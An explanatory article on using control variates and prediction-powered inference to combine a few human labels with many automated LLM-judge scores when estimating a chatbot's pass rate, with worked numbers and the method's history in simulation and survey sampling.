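# Control variates for model evaluation: combining automated evaluators with human labels

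## Estimating a system's quality from few human labels and many automated scores

In AI evaluation, a control variate is a cheap automated score used to reduce the random error in an estimate based on a small number of human judgements. The technique comes from computer simulation and reached AI evaluation mostly under the name prediction-powered inference, a statistical framework from 2023. It suits a problem that nearly everyone who tests language models faces. They want to know how people would rate a system's outputs, but human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so the budget may cover only a few hundred. An automated evaluator can score every output, but it makes mistakes, and they may not cancel out.

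The automated evaluator is often a second language model instructed to grade the first one's answers, called an LLM judge. Older kinds include reward models, which are networks trained to predict human preferences, and metrics that count overlapping words. Here, "judge" refers to all of them. Their main advantage is that they cost much less than human graders. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran three low-priced language models on about 5,000 grading decisions, for between $0.37 and $4.11 per thousand. At those rates, ten thousand verdicts cost about $4 to $41, far less than paying physicians to grade the same answers.

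The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), joint official guidance from nine countries and the European Union, tells testers to check an automated judge against human judgements on a representative sample. It also lists prediction-powered inference as one technique they might use.

### The quantity to estimate

Take a chatbot and a pool of 10,000 of its answers. People read 400 of them, drawn at random, and mark each one pass or fail. A judge marks all 10,000. On the 400 answers with both kinds of verdict, the results are these:

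| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human passes** | 252 | 28 | 280 |
| **Human fails** | 36 | 84 | 120 |
| **Total** | 288 | 112 | 400 |

On the other 9,600 answers there are only the judge's verdicts, and it passes 7,200 of them, or 75%.

Y is the human score of an answer (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), and F is the judge's score of the same answer. The labelled sample has n = 400 items, the unlabelled sample has N = 9,600, and the pool has M = n + N = 10,000. The target, θ, is the average of Y over the whole population of answers that the pool represents. With pass/fail scores, θ is the share of answers that people would pass. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines a system's true accuracy in the same way.

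That definition requires two choices. The first is whose verdict counts, because people disagree. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026), two annotators graded the same answers to questions about videos and gave the same verdict on 85% of one dataset and 86% of another. So the tester has to fix a rule in advance, such as one trained reader's verdict or a majority of three, and the estimate treats the result as the truth. If the readers share a blind spot, θ will reflect it, and no statistical method will remove it.

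The other choice is the population of questions. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US standards agency, distinguishes a system's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The two can differ, and the second is always more uncertain because the benchmark's questions are then a sample. Here the target is the wider population.

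### The human-only estimate

An estimator is a rule for guessing an unknown quantity from a sample. The obvious rule is to average the human scores, which gives 0.70 for 280 passes out of 400.

We can judge the rule by how its guesses would vary if we repeated the exercise many times, with a fresh random draw of 400 answers each time. The estimator's *bias* is the average guess minus the true θ. Its *variance* is the average squared distance of the guesses from their own average, and its *standard error* is the square root of the variance, which has the same units as the pass rate.

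The human-only estimate is unbiased because the answers are drawn at random. The expected score of each drawn answer is the population average θ, so the expected average of the 400 scores is also θ. This holds for any sample size and however much the answers differ. If the labellers had instead picked answers that looked interesting, the expected score of a picked answer might not be θ, and the estimate could be biased.

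The scatter is the trouble. When the draws are independent, the variance of the average is the variance of a single score divided by n. A score that is 1 with probability θ and 0 otherwise has variance θ(1 − θ), here about 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. So the variance of the estimate is 0.21/400 = 0.000525, and the standard error is its square root, 0.0229. Roughly 95% of the time an estimate like this lands within two standard errors of the truth, which leaves room for a pass rate anywhere from about 65% to 75%. (Had the tester cared only about these particular 10,000 answers, the standard error would be slightly smaller, 0.0225, because the labels already cover 4% of them.)

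The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so halving it takes four times as many labels. Reducing it to 0.01, where a difference of two or three points begins to be distinguishable from noise, would take 2,100 labels instead of 400.

### The judge-only average

The judge's pass rate on the 9,600 unlabelled answers is 0.75, with a standard error of only 0.0044 because the sample is so large. Readers shown an estimate of 75%, plus or minus one percentage point, would probably consider the question of the system's quality settled.

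But as Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, the average of a judge's verdicts estimates the probability that the judge passes an answer, which in general equals the system's true accuracy only if the judge is perfect. The difference between the two is the judge's bias, and it does not shrink as verdicts accumulate. With a million verdicts, the standard error in the example would fall to about 0.0004, but the bias would stay the same. Fiedler notes that testers nonetheless commonly report raw judge scores with neither a correction nor an interval.

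For pass/fail verdicts the bias follows from two error rates. Suppose the judge passes a fraction q₁ of the answers that people pass, and fails a fraction q₀ of the answers that people fail. Its expected pass rate is then

q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ),

the good answers it rightly passes plus the bad ones it lets through. In the table, q₁ is 252/280 = 0.9 and q₀ is 84/120 = 0.7, the same values that Lee and colleagues use to illustrate the problem. With those numbers the expected pass rate is 0.3 + 0.6θ. A system whose true pass rate is 0.50 scores 0.60, while one at 0.90 scores 0.84. The judge is too generous to weak systems and too harsh on strong ones, with the crossover at 0.75, and a true difference of 40 points between two systems shrinks to 24.

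That is the tidy case, in which the error rates stay put. Measured biases are messier. Rao and Callison-Burch compared judges with human labels on two sets of pass/fail decisions. In HealthBench, physicians had decided whether chatbot replies to health questions met given criteria, and in RiceChem, teaching assistants had done the same for students' chemistry answers. The percentage of decisions that came out as a pass was:

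| Source of the verdicts | HealthBench (406 decisions) | RiceChem (819 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 53.7 | 59.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.9 | 61.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 53.9 | 52.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.2 | 63.4 |
| Perplexity's Decider | 65.0 | 63.0 |

The Decider is a model that returns probabilities over fixed answers and writes no text. The judges' pass rates on HealthBench span 25 points, even though the replies and criteria are the same. A judge's bias also changes from one task to the next. Luna is 14 points too strict on HealthBench and 2 points too lenient on RiceChem. Gemini's pass rate is almost exactly right on HealthBench, but it is 7 points too strict on RiceChem. Its HealthBench result is partly luck, because it got 83 of the 406 decisions wrong, and the 42 undeserved passes nearly cancelled out the 41 undeserved fails.

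The number of individual mistakes a judge makes is a poor guide to the bias in its average score. Ahmad and colleagues held 200 answers fixed and changed only the four worked examples in the judge's prompt. With two "yes" and two "no" examples, the judge accepted 55.0% of the answers, close to the human consensus of 56.5%. With three "yes" examples and one "no", it accepted 86.0%. The number of wrong verdicts rose only from 69 to 73, but the first prompt produced 33 false acceptances and 36 false rejections, which nearly cancelled out, while the second produced 66 and 7. On a second dataset, the lopsided prompt pushed the acceptance rate to 83.0%, against a consensus of 63.5%. The judge was a small, older model, Llama-3.1-8B, and the lopsided set also had a different mix of question types, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current judges. A version of the test with a single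 example, which partly avoids the problem with question types, moved scores in the same direction.

A judge's bias can also depend on whose work it is grading, so a bias measured once may not be the right amount to subtract from every system's scores. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had language models grade one another on HealthBench and removed each judge's general leniency from its scores. GPT-5 still gave its own replies about 4 points too many out of 100, and the much smaller Gemma-4B gave itself nearly 11 too many. These figures are only approximate because the reference was a majority vote of five other judge models, not human labels. Some judges favoured their own outputs even on tasks where a program could check every criterion, and pooling several judges reduced the effect without removing it.

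The size and even the sign of the bias therefore remain unknown until people label some of the answers being evaluated. In the running example, people have labelled 400 answers. The judge passes 72% of these and people pass 70%, which suggests a bias of +0.02. But this estimate comes from the same 400 answers and has a standard error of 0.02, so the judge might have no bias or might be 6 points too generous.

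### How closely the two scores move together

In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) contrast the same two estimates for comparisons of machine-translation systems. The estimate from human labels is unbiased but noisy, while the one from automatic metrics is biased but has a tiny variance. They argue that automatic metrics are unreliable alone but wasteful to ignore. The metrics are worth keeping because they carry information about individual answers, even when their overall average is wrong.

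The agreement rate, the share of items on which the judge and human give the same verdict, is (252 + 84)/400 = 84% here. Two graders who assigned verdicts at random with the same pass rates would still agree about 59% of the time. A different measure matters for estimation.

*Covariance* captures whether two scores tend to be high on the same items. For each item, take the distance of the human score from its average and the distance of the judge's score from its own average, and multiply them; the covariance is the mean of these products. It is positive when the two scores rise and fall together, and zero when the one gives no linear guide to the other. For pass/fail scores it reduces to the share of items that both pass, minus the product of the two pass rates:

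252/400 − 0.70 × 0.72 = 0.630 − 0.504 = 0.126.

Had the two sets of verdicts been unrelated, about 202 answers would have passed with both graders. The actual number is 252.

Covariance depends on the scales of the scores, so statisticians divide it by the two standard deviations (the square roots of the variances) to get the *correlation*, ρ, which runs from −1 to 1. The human scores have variance 0.21 and the judge's have variance 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016, so ρ = 0.126/√(0.21 × 0.2016) = 0.612 and ρ² = 0.375.

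The squared correlation is the share of the variance in human scores that the judge's verdict accounts for. Across all the labelled answers, the human score has variance 0.21. People passed 252 of the 288 answers that the judge passed (87.5%) and 28 of the 112 that it failed (25%). Within those two groups, the variance of the human score averages 0.131, which is 37.5% lower, so the squared correlation is 0.375.

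The judge's verdicts can be useful even if they are wrong on average. If a judge marked every essay exactly ten points too high, its average would be ten points too high, but its scores would still have a correlation of 1 with the human scores, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change how the scores vary from essay to essay.

The judge passed 72% of the 400 labelled answers and 75% of the 9,600 unlabelled ones, a difference that neither estimate uses. The judge's bias cannot explain this gap, because the same judge scored both groups and the answers were divided between them at random. The gap is about 1.3 standard errors, well within what random sampling would produce, but it is weak evidence that the labelled answers were slightly worse than the rest. If so, the human pass rate of 0.70 is probably a little low.

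## The control variate in simulation and survey sampling

The control variate method uses the gap between the judge's two pass rates, 72% and 75%, to calculate a correction. Its classical form comes from computer simulation and handles a slightly easier case, where we know the average of the automated score exactly. So suppose for now that we know the judge would pass exactly 75% of the whole population of answers.

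*Simulation Efficiency and an Introduction to Variance Reduction Methods* (Haugh, 2017) explains control variates using the weather in an imaginary country called Grassland. We want to estimate its average midday temperature from temperature and rainfall readings on randomly chosen days. We also know the country's average rainfall, and that it tends to rain more in the cold season. If the sampled days are wetter than average, the sample probably contains too many cold days, so its average temperature is probably too low and we should adjust it upward.

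### The estimator and its best coefficient

Write E[F] for the population average of the control F, and pick a number β. For each labelled item, replace the score Y with

Y − β(F − E[F]).

Averaging over the n labelled items gives the control variate estimate,

θ̂ = Ȳ − β(F̄ − E[F]),

where the bars mean averages over the labelled sample. The bracket is the sampling error in the control, which we can calculate because we know E[F]. The sampling error in Ȳ is invisible, and the method uses the first error as a guide to the second.

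For any fixed β, the estimate is unbiased, however inaccurate the judge is. In a random sample the expected value of F̄ is E[F], so the bracketed term is zero on average. A constant bias in the judge's scores cancels because it shifts F̄ and E[F] equally. The units don't matter either, since a judge that scores out of 100 instead of out of 1 needs a β one hundredth the size.

The choice of β does affect the variance. For a single item it is

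Var(Y) − 2β Cov(Y, F) + β² Var(F),

and the variance of the estimate is this divided by n. The middle term is the noise that the correction cancels, and the last is the noise that the control brings with it. As a function of β the expression is a U-shaped curve. Setting its slope to zero gives −2 Cov(Y, F) + 2β Var(F) = 0, so the lowest point is at

β* = Cov(Y, F) / Var(F).

Putting β* back into the formula leaves

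Var(Y) − Cov(Y, F)² / Var(F) = (1 − ρ²) Var(Y).

In the chatbot example the covariance is 0.126 and the judge's variance is 0.2016, so β* is 0.625. The judge's pass rate on the labelled answers is three points below the assumed 75%, so the estimate rises by 0.625 × 0.03, from 0.700 to 0.719. The variance per answer falls from 0.21 to 0.131, and the standard error from 0.0229 to 0.0181. A human-only estimate would need 640 labels for that precision.

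The variance reduction depends on the square of the correlation, so the sign does not matter, and a control is useless only if the correlation is zero. In Grassland the covariance is negative, so β* is negative too, and the correction raises the temperature estimate when the sample is wet. Similarly, a judge that reliably gave bad answers higher marks would be just as useful as an equally reliable judge that gave good answers higher marks.

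The coefficient doesn't have to be exactly right. At any other β, the variance exceeds its minimum by (β − β*)² Var(F), so a coefficient that is 20% off loses only 4% of the possible reduction. The control reduces variance for every β between 0 and 2β*. Beyond 2β*, the estimate is still unbiased but has higher variance than the plain human average.

The payoff depends steeply on the correlation. Glasserman (2003), in *Variance Reduction Techniques*, a chapter of a textbook on simulation in finance, gives the speed-up for correlations of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70 and concludes that a control needs a rather high correlation to be of much use. The same formula, 1/(1 − ρ²), gives the other rows here:

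| Correlation ρ | Share of labels saved, ρ² | Labels needed without the control, for each one with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 90% | 10.3 |
| 0.90 | 81% | 5.3 |
| 0.70 | 49% | 2.0 |
| 0.61 (the example) | 37.5% | 1.6 |
| 0.50 | 25% | 1.3 |
| 0.35 | 12% | 1.1 |

Haugh's rule of thumb is that a control variate should cut variance at least five- to ten-fold. That standard is sensible when another draw takes a fraction of a second of computing, but it is too strict for human labels. In the example, 250 labels plus the judge would match 400 labels alone, and having 150 fewer answers to read saves substantial money if the readers are physicians. Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, restate the classical result for contests between two chatbots and call ρ² the human annotation saving ratio. They report savings of up to 12.2% with a ready-made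 judge and up to 24.8% after further training on existing human votes. Reductions of this size would count as failures in most simulation work.

### A worked example from simulation

Monte Carlo simulation estimates a quantity by averaging many random draws. A simple example is estimating the average of e^U, where U is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The exact answer is e − 1, or about 1.71828, so the estimate is easy to check. The plain approach is to draw many values of U, compute e^U for each and average the results.

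The obvious control is U itself, whose average is exactly 1/2. With Y = e^U and F = U, everything in the formula can be worked out by hand:

- Var(Y) = (e² − 1)/2 − (e − 1)² = 0.2420
- Var(F) = 1/12 = 0.0833
- Cov(Y, F) = 1 − (e − 1)/2 = (3 − e)/2 = 0.1409
- β* = 6(3 − e) = 1.690
- ρ² = 0.1409² / (0.2420 × 0.0833) = 0.984

Suppose the draws of U average 0.49, which is 0.01 too low. We then add 1.69 × 0.01, or about 0.017, to the average of e^U. This correction reduces the variance per draw to 0.0039, about 61 times smaller than before.

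Bierlaire ran this example with 10,000 draws in *Variance reduction* and got an estimate of 1.7180. The control variate reduced the variance per draw from 0.24 to 0.0038, giving a standard error of about 0.0006. Plain averaging would need more than 600,000 draws to reach the same standard error.

The control works so well because e^U is nearly a straight line between 0 and 1. It rises from 1 to 2.72, and the best-fitting line stays within 0.16 of it. A linear correction removes the variation that the line explains and leaves the variation due to curvature. The gain is smaller when the relationship is further from linear. When Haugh estimated the average of e^((U + W)²), where U and W are random numbers, using e^(U + W) as the control reduced the variance by a factor of about four.

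### Estimating the coefficient from the same data

So far β* has been a known number. In practice the tester has to estimate it, usually from the same labelled items, by replacing the covariance and variance with their sample versions:

β̂ = Σ(Fᵢ − F̄)(Yᵢ − Ȳ) / Σ(Fᵢ − F̄)².

This is the slope of the least-squares line through the points (Fᵢ, Yᵢ). As Glasserman points out, the control variate estimate is the height of that line at F = E[F]. For the chatbot, all the points lie at F = 0 or F = 1, and the line runs through the human pass rate in each group, which is 25% for the answers that the judge failed and 87.5% for those it passed. Its slope is the difference, 0.625. At F = 0.72, the judge's pass rate in the labelled sample, the height of the line is 0.70, the human-only estimate. At F = 0.75, the height is 0.719, the control variate estimate.

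We can get the same number without drawing a line by weighting the human pass rate within each of the two groups by the group's true share, which gives 0.75 × 0.875 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.719. Survey statisticians call this post-stratification. With a pass/fail judge, the control variate estimate with a fitted coefficient is identical to the post-stratified estimate. Glynn and Szechtman, in *Some New Perspectives on the Method of Control Variates*, connect control variates to stratification and several other techniques in more general settings.

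Estimating the coefficient can introduce a small bias. The proof of unbiasedness relied on β being fixed, so that β(F̄ − E[F]) is zero on average. But β̂ changes from sample to sample. If it tends to be larger in samples where F̄ is high, the product no longer averages to zero.

The bias shrinks as 1/n and the standard error only as 1/√n, so the bias soon becomes too small to matter. For e^U the bias is about −0.056/n. With 100 draws that is −0.0006, about a tenth of the standard error of 0.0063, and with 10,000 draws it is less than a hundredth of the standard error. A pass/fail judge introduces no such bias, provided both verdicts occur in the labelled sample, because the line fits both group averages exactly. Zhou and colleagues say that ignoring the bias is standard practice, citing Owen's textbook on Monte Carlo methods, and their own experiments supported doing so.

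Haugh's algorithm removes the bias entirely by estimating the coefficient in a separate pilot run and then applying it to fresh draws. But a tester who used 50 of 400 labels for the pilot and left them out of the final average would raise the variance by about 14%. Because the bias is usually negligible, removing it this way is not worth the added variance. A more serious problem with small labelled samples is that confidence intervals can be too narrow.

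### Several controls

A tester may have more than one cheap score: verdicts from three different language models, say, plus the length of each answer. Each can serve as a control with its own coefficient, and the estimate becomes

θ̂ = Ȳ − β₁(F̄₁ − E[F₁]) − … − β_d(F̄_d − E[F_d])

for d controls. The best coefficients are those of a multiple regression of Y on all the controls, with an intercept. The remaining variance is (1 − R²)Var(Y), where R² is the share of the variance in Y that the best linear combination of the controls accounts for. With a single control, R² is just ρ².

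If we knew the best coefficients, an extra control could never hurt, since a useless one would get a weight of zero. Estimated coefficients are never exactly zero, though, and each adds some noise. Lavenberg and Welch (1981), in *A Perspective on the Use of Control Variables to Increase the Efficiency*, two IBM researchers surveying the method for simulation users, treated this as one of its main practical problems. Szechtman (2003), in *Control Variates Techniques for Monte Carlo Simulation*, gives their result as

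Var(θ̂) / Var(Ȳ) = (1 − R²) × (n − 2)/(n − d − 2).

The last fraction is the *loss factor*, the price of having to estimate d coefficients from n items. Some values are:

| Number of controls | Loss factor, 50 labelled items | Loss factor, 400 labelled items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 1.003 |
| 5 | 1.12 | 1.01 |
| 20 | 1.71 | 1.05 |

The formula assumes that the scores jointly follow a normal distribution. Pass/fail verdicts don't, so the formula is only a guide for them. For large samples, the factor is close to 1 + d/n under weaker assumptions.

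Rearranging the formula shows that a set of controls reduces the variance only if R² is greater than d/(n − 2). With 400 labels, a single judge needs a correlation above about 0.05. Adding controls to a judge that already works is harder to justify, because the full set must do better than that judge alone. If the judge has a ρ² of 0.375 and the tester is considering 19 more scorers, the full set would need an R² above about 0.41 with 400 labels, or about 0.63 with 50.

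The R² measured on the labelled sample won't reveal the problem, because it goes up with every added control, even a worthless one. Fitting 20 columns of random numbers to the normally distributed scores of 50 items would produce an R² of about 0.41 on average.

Simulation researchers have advised keeping the set of control variates small. Lavenberg, Moeller and Welch (1982), in *Statistical Results on Control Variables with Application to Queueing Network Simulation*, got good variance reduction with a small number of controls. Rubinstein and Marcus (1985), in *Efficiency of Multivariate Control Variates in Monte Carlo Simulation*, studied simulations that estimate several quantities at once and reached much the same conclusion. Large sets can work when there are many draws. Portier and Segers (2019), in *Monte Carlo Integration with a Growing Number of Control Variates*, develop a theory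 for a number of controls that grows without limit. A tester with only a few hundred labels would usually do better with one good judge, or two that make different mistakes.

### Origins in Monte Carlo work

Monte Carlo methods developed alongside the first digital computers, as researchers tried to model nuclear fission and fusion in the 1940s and early 1950s. Computing time was scarce, so they looked for ways to get more precision from each run. *History of Improving Statistical Efficiency* (Barton, Nakayama and Schruben, 2017) traces control variates to two 1954 publications, a report by Herman Kahn at RAND and a paper by Fieller and Hartley. A 1964 book by Hammersley and Handscomb presented the technique with the other main methods of variance reduction, and people who simulated queues, inventories and factories adopted it. According to Szechtman, the 1981 survey by Lavenberg and Welch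 was the first complete and rigorous account.

Simulation researchers distinguish two kinds of control. An *internal* control is a quantity with a known average that the simulation already produces. Haugh's example is a barbershop whose owner wants to know the average total time customers spend waiting per day. The total time customers spend in the barber's chair is an internal control. It should be higher on days with long waits, and its average is the mean length of a haircut multiplied by the expected number of customers.

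An *external* control comes from a second, simpler model run on the same random inputs. Szechtman gives the example of pricing a stock option (a right to buy shares later at a fixed price) when the volatility of the share price keeps changing. No simple formula covers that case, but the Black–Scholes formula gives the exact price when volatility is constant. The analyst simulates both versions with the same random numbers, then uses the difference between the simple version's simulated average and its known value to correct the estimate from the complicated version.

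An LLM judge is closest to an external control because it grades the same answers as the human grader, but more cheaply and crudely. The important difference is that the judge's average cannot be calculated from a formula.

### The same method in survey sampling

Survey statisticians arrived at the same algebra from a different problem. They often know one quantity for every member of a population, from a census or register, and want to estimate another that they can measure only on a sample. In 1802 Laplace estimated the population of France from a sample of its communes. He multiplied the number of births in the country by the ratio of inhabitants to registered births in the sampled communes. This is now called a *ratio estimator*, Ȳ × E[F]/F̄, with births as the control.

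Two other estimators look more like the simulation formula. The *difference estimator* starts from the known population average of the control and adds the average difference between Y and F in the sample, which amounts to fixing β at 1. Prediction-powered inference in its original form likewise gives the correction a weight of 1. The *regression estimator* uses the least-squares slope instead. Applied to the 400 labelled answers, with the judge's overall pass rate still assumed to be exactly 75%, the estimators give these results:

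| Estimator | Coefficient β | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 0 | 0.700 | 0.0229 |
| Difference | 1 | 0.730 | 0.0200 |
| Ratio | 0.97 | 0.729 | 0.0197 |
| Regression | 0.625 | 0.719 | 0.0181 |

The ratio estimator has no explicit coefficient, but in large samples it behaves like a linear correction with β equal to E[Y]/E[F], here about 0.97. Szechtman explains that any smooth non-linear use of a control is also equivalent in large samples to a linear correction with some coefficient, so it cannot beat the linear correction with the best coefficient.

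The difference and ratio estimators both overcorrect here. They still improve on the human-only estimate, but they might not with a weaker judge. If the best coefficient were below 0.5, a fixed coefficient of 1 would be more than twice the best value and would increase the variance.

Statisticians in the 1920s also used known averages in a riskier way, to choose the sample itself. *Reconsidering Neyman on Experimentation and Sampling* (Fienberg and Tanur, 1995) describes this purposive selection, in which the investigator picked whole groups so that the sample would match the population on certain controls. Gini and Galvani, for instance, kept the records of 29 of the 214 large districts in Italy's 1921 census as a representative sample. In Fienberg and Tanur's account, a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman effectively ended purposive selection in favour of random selection.

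A hand-picked sample can match the population on every control and still be unrepresentative in other ways, and there is no sound way to calculate how large the resulting error might be. The same objection applies to a tester who hand-picks answers for labelling until the judge's pass rate on them looks right. The regression estimator uses the same information about the controls, but it works with a random sample and corrects for any mismatch afterwards.

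All these methods need the population average of the control. When no census supplies it, the investigator can estimate it from a second, larger sample in which only the control, the easier quantity to measure, is recorded. This is called *double sampling*. An early example is *The estimation of leaf area in field crops* (Watson, 1937), from the Rothamsted agricultural research station in England. Watson wanted the average leaf area of a crop. Weighing a leaf is quicker than measuring its area, so the method was to weigh a large sample of leaves, measure the area of a small subsample, and use regression to find how the ratio of area to weight changed with weight.

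The regression was necessary because heavier leaves had less area per gram, so multiplying the average weight by the average area per gram overestimates the average leaf area. Watson also stressed that the small subsample had to be drawn strictly at random from the whole population.

Cambridge University Press's *Crossref Citations* list for the paper includes a 1939 article on sampling by William Cochran and a 1960 article by Tikkiwal on the theory of regression and double sampling. Neyman also worked on the problem. *Paradigms in Statistical Inference for Finite Populations*, a history of the field, describes a theory of double sampling as his last contribution to survey sampling. The survey version of the control variate is therefore older than the simulation version, and Nelson notes in *Variance Reduction in Simulation Experiments* that sampling theory in general predates simulation.

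For the chatbot's tester, the judge's verdicts correspond to Watson's leaf weights, and the human labels correspond to his measured areas. The tester can easily collect thousands of verdicts. The judge's pass rate over the whole population is unknown, but the average of the pool of 10,000 verdicts estimates it closely. Using this estimate in place of the true rate adds only about 2% to the variance of the corrected estimate.

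## Building the estimator from human labels and an automated evaluator

The judge's true average is unknown, so the tester has to estimate it from the unlabelled answers. Engineers have the same difficulty when they use a simplified simulation as the control for an expensive one, because they rarely know the simplified version's true average either. Gorodetsky, Geraci and colleagues (2018), in *A Generalized Approximate Control Variate Framework for Multifidelity Uncertainty Quantification*, call a control of this kind an *approximate control variate*. The estimator keeps its form, with a sample average where the known average used to be:

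θ̂ = Ȳ + λ(F̄_N − F̄).

F̄_N is the judge's average on the N unlabelled items, λ is the coefficient, and the other two averages are over the labelled sample, as before. Random selection gives F̄_N and F̄ the same expected value, so the estimate is still unbiased for any λ fixed in advance.

### The procedure

1. Score the pool. Run the judge on all M = n + N answers. Settle its model and prompt before collecting the labels, because a judge adjusted to fit those labels will look more accurate on them than it is elsewhere. The scores can be on any scale. Zhou and colleagues, who compared pairs of chatbot replies, turned a reward model's scores r₁ and r₂ for the two replies into a probability that the first one wins, 1/(1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)).
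2. Draw the labelled sample. Let a random number generator choose n answers from the pool, and have people score every one of them, including the tedious and the ambiguous.
3. Compute the coefficient. On the labelled answers, calculate the covariance of the human and judge scores and the variance of the judge scores. Then λ = Cov(Y, F) / ((1 + n/N) Var(F)).
4. Correct. Add λ(F̄_N − F̄) to the human average.
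5. Report the estimate with its standard error, along with n, N, λ and the human-only estimate, so that readers can see how far the judge moved the result.

### The best coefficient and the variance

The formula for λ in step 3 comes from minimising the variance, as before, with one extra term. Write the estimator as (Ȳ − λF̄) + λF̄_N. The first part depends only on the labelled items and the second only on the unlabelled ones. These are independent draws, so their variances add:

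Var(θ̂) = [Var(Y) − 2λ Cov(Y, F) + λ² Var(F)]/n + λ² Var(F)/N.

The last term is the price of not knowing the judge's true average. Collecting the two λ² terms gives

Var(θ̂) = [Var(Y) − 2λ Cov(Y, F) + λ²(1 + n/N) Var(F)]/n.

This is again a U-shaped curve in λ. Its slope is zero at

λ* = Cov(Y, F) / ((1 + n/N) Var(F)),

and putting λ* back into the variance leaves

Var(θ̂) = Var(Y)/n × (1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)).

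Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the same result for LLM judges. They call the reciprocal of the last bracket the *sample efficiency factor*. Multiplying n by this factor gives the effective sample size.

The factor 1/(1 + n/N) equals N/M, the share of the pool that people have not labelled. Using the judge therefore reduces the variance by a fraction equal to ρ² times this share.

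For the chatbot, n/N is 400/9,600, or 0.0417. The covariance is 0.126 and the judge's variance is 0.2016, so

λ = 0.126 / (1.0417 × 0.2016) = 0.6.

The judge passed 75% of the unlabelled answers and 72% of the labelled ones, so the corrected estimate is 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.718. The unlabelled share is 0.96 and ρ² is 0.375, so the variance falls by 0.96 × 0.375 = 36%, from 0.000525 to 0.000336. The standard error falls from 0.0229 to 0.0183. The effective sample size is 400/0.64 = 625, so using the judge's verdicts reduces the variance as much as adding 225 human labels would.

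### Why the judge needs unlabelled items

Nearly 98% of the remaining variance in the example comes from the 400 labelled answers and only about 2% from the 9,600 unlabelled ones. More verdicts from the judge would hardly help. Having far fewer would hurt, as the variance formula shows when N changes and everything else stays the same:

| Unlabelled answers (N) | Variance removed | Standard error | Effective sample size |
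|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.0229 | 400 |
| 400 | 19% | 0.0207 | 492 |
| 1,600 | 30% | 0.0192 | 571 |
| 9,600 | 36% | 0.0183 | 625 |
| Unlimited | 37.5% | 0.0181 | 640 |

If people have labelled every answer, the automated judge cannot improve the estimate, even if it agrees with them almost perfectly. The correction compares the judge's scores on the labelled answers with its scores on a larger sample, and without unlabelled answers there is no larger sample.

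*The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) used control variates to evaluate summarisation and question-answering systems five years before prediction-powered inference appeared. The paper also states that, without extra items that have automated scores but no human labels, no estimator, even one that uses the metric, beats the plain average of the human labels in the worst case.

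When a tester has two judges, one good and one very cheap, it is better to compare each judge's average on the labelled items directly with its average on a larger sample, and to give each judge its own coefficient. With enough cheap scores, this approach gets the full benefit of all the judges together. The alternative is to chain them, using the good judge to correct the human average and the cheap one only to estimate the good judge's average. Gorodetsky and colleagues prove that chained schemes like this can never reduce the variance by more than a single control with a known average would, however many cheap models the chain includes.

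### Averaging the judge over the whole pool

Zhou and colleagues average the judge over the entire pool, including the labelled items, and use the coefficient β = Cov(Y, F)/Var(F) without the factor for n/N. The judge passed 288 + 7,200 = 7,488 of the 10,000 answers, or 74.88%. With β = 0.625 the estimate is

0.70 + 0.625 × (0.7488 − 0.72) = 0.718,

exactly as before.

The two forms agree on every dataset, provided the tester pairs each average with its own coefficient. The labelled items are part of the pool, so the pool average lies closer to the labelled average than F̄_N does. The gap shrinks by the factor N/M, from 0.03 to 0.0288, and β is λ divided by that same factor, so the two changes cancel. Using β = 0.625 with the unlabelled average would overcorrect slightly.

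Software packages can still give slightly different answers because they estimate the judge's variance from different items. Zhou and colleagues use the labelled items, which give a variance of 0.2016. The PPI++ method, described below, uses the whole pool, which gives 0.7488 × 0.2512 = 0.188. With that variance, λ is 0.643 and the estimate is 0.719. The two estimates differ by less than a tenth of the standard error.

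### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) was written for scientists who have a few trusted measurements and many predictions from a machine-learning model, with examples from fields such as astronomy, genomics and ecology. Its estimator of an average starts from the predictions rather than the measurements. It takes the model's average prediction on the unlabelled items and subtracts the model's average error on the labelled ones, called the *rectifier*. For the chatbot, the judge's average is 0.75 and the rectifier is 0.72 − 0.70 = 0.02, so the estimate is 0.73.

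Rearranging the terms shows that this is a control variate:

F̄_N − (F̄ − Ȳ) = Ȳ + (F̄_N − F̄).

The right-hand side is the estimator at the start of this section with λ = 1, so correcting the judge's average with human labels gives the same estimate as correcting the human average with the judge's scores.

The variance of the PPI estimate is Var(Y − F)/n + Var(F)/N. In the example, the difference between the human and judge scores has variance 0.1596, so the total is 0.000399 + 0.000021 = 0.00042. The standard error is 0.0205 and the effective sample size is 500. PPI gains the equivalent of 100 labels, less than half of what the best coefficient gains from the same data.

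PPI's estimator for averages was not new. Its main contribution was to handle other targets, such as the median. If people grade answers from 0 to 100, the share of answers graded at or below a value t is an average in which each answer counts as 1 if its grade is at or below t and 0 otherwise. PPI estimates this share by taking the judge's share on the unlabelled answers and correcting it with the labelled ones. The estimated median is the t at which the corrected share reaches one half.

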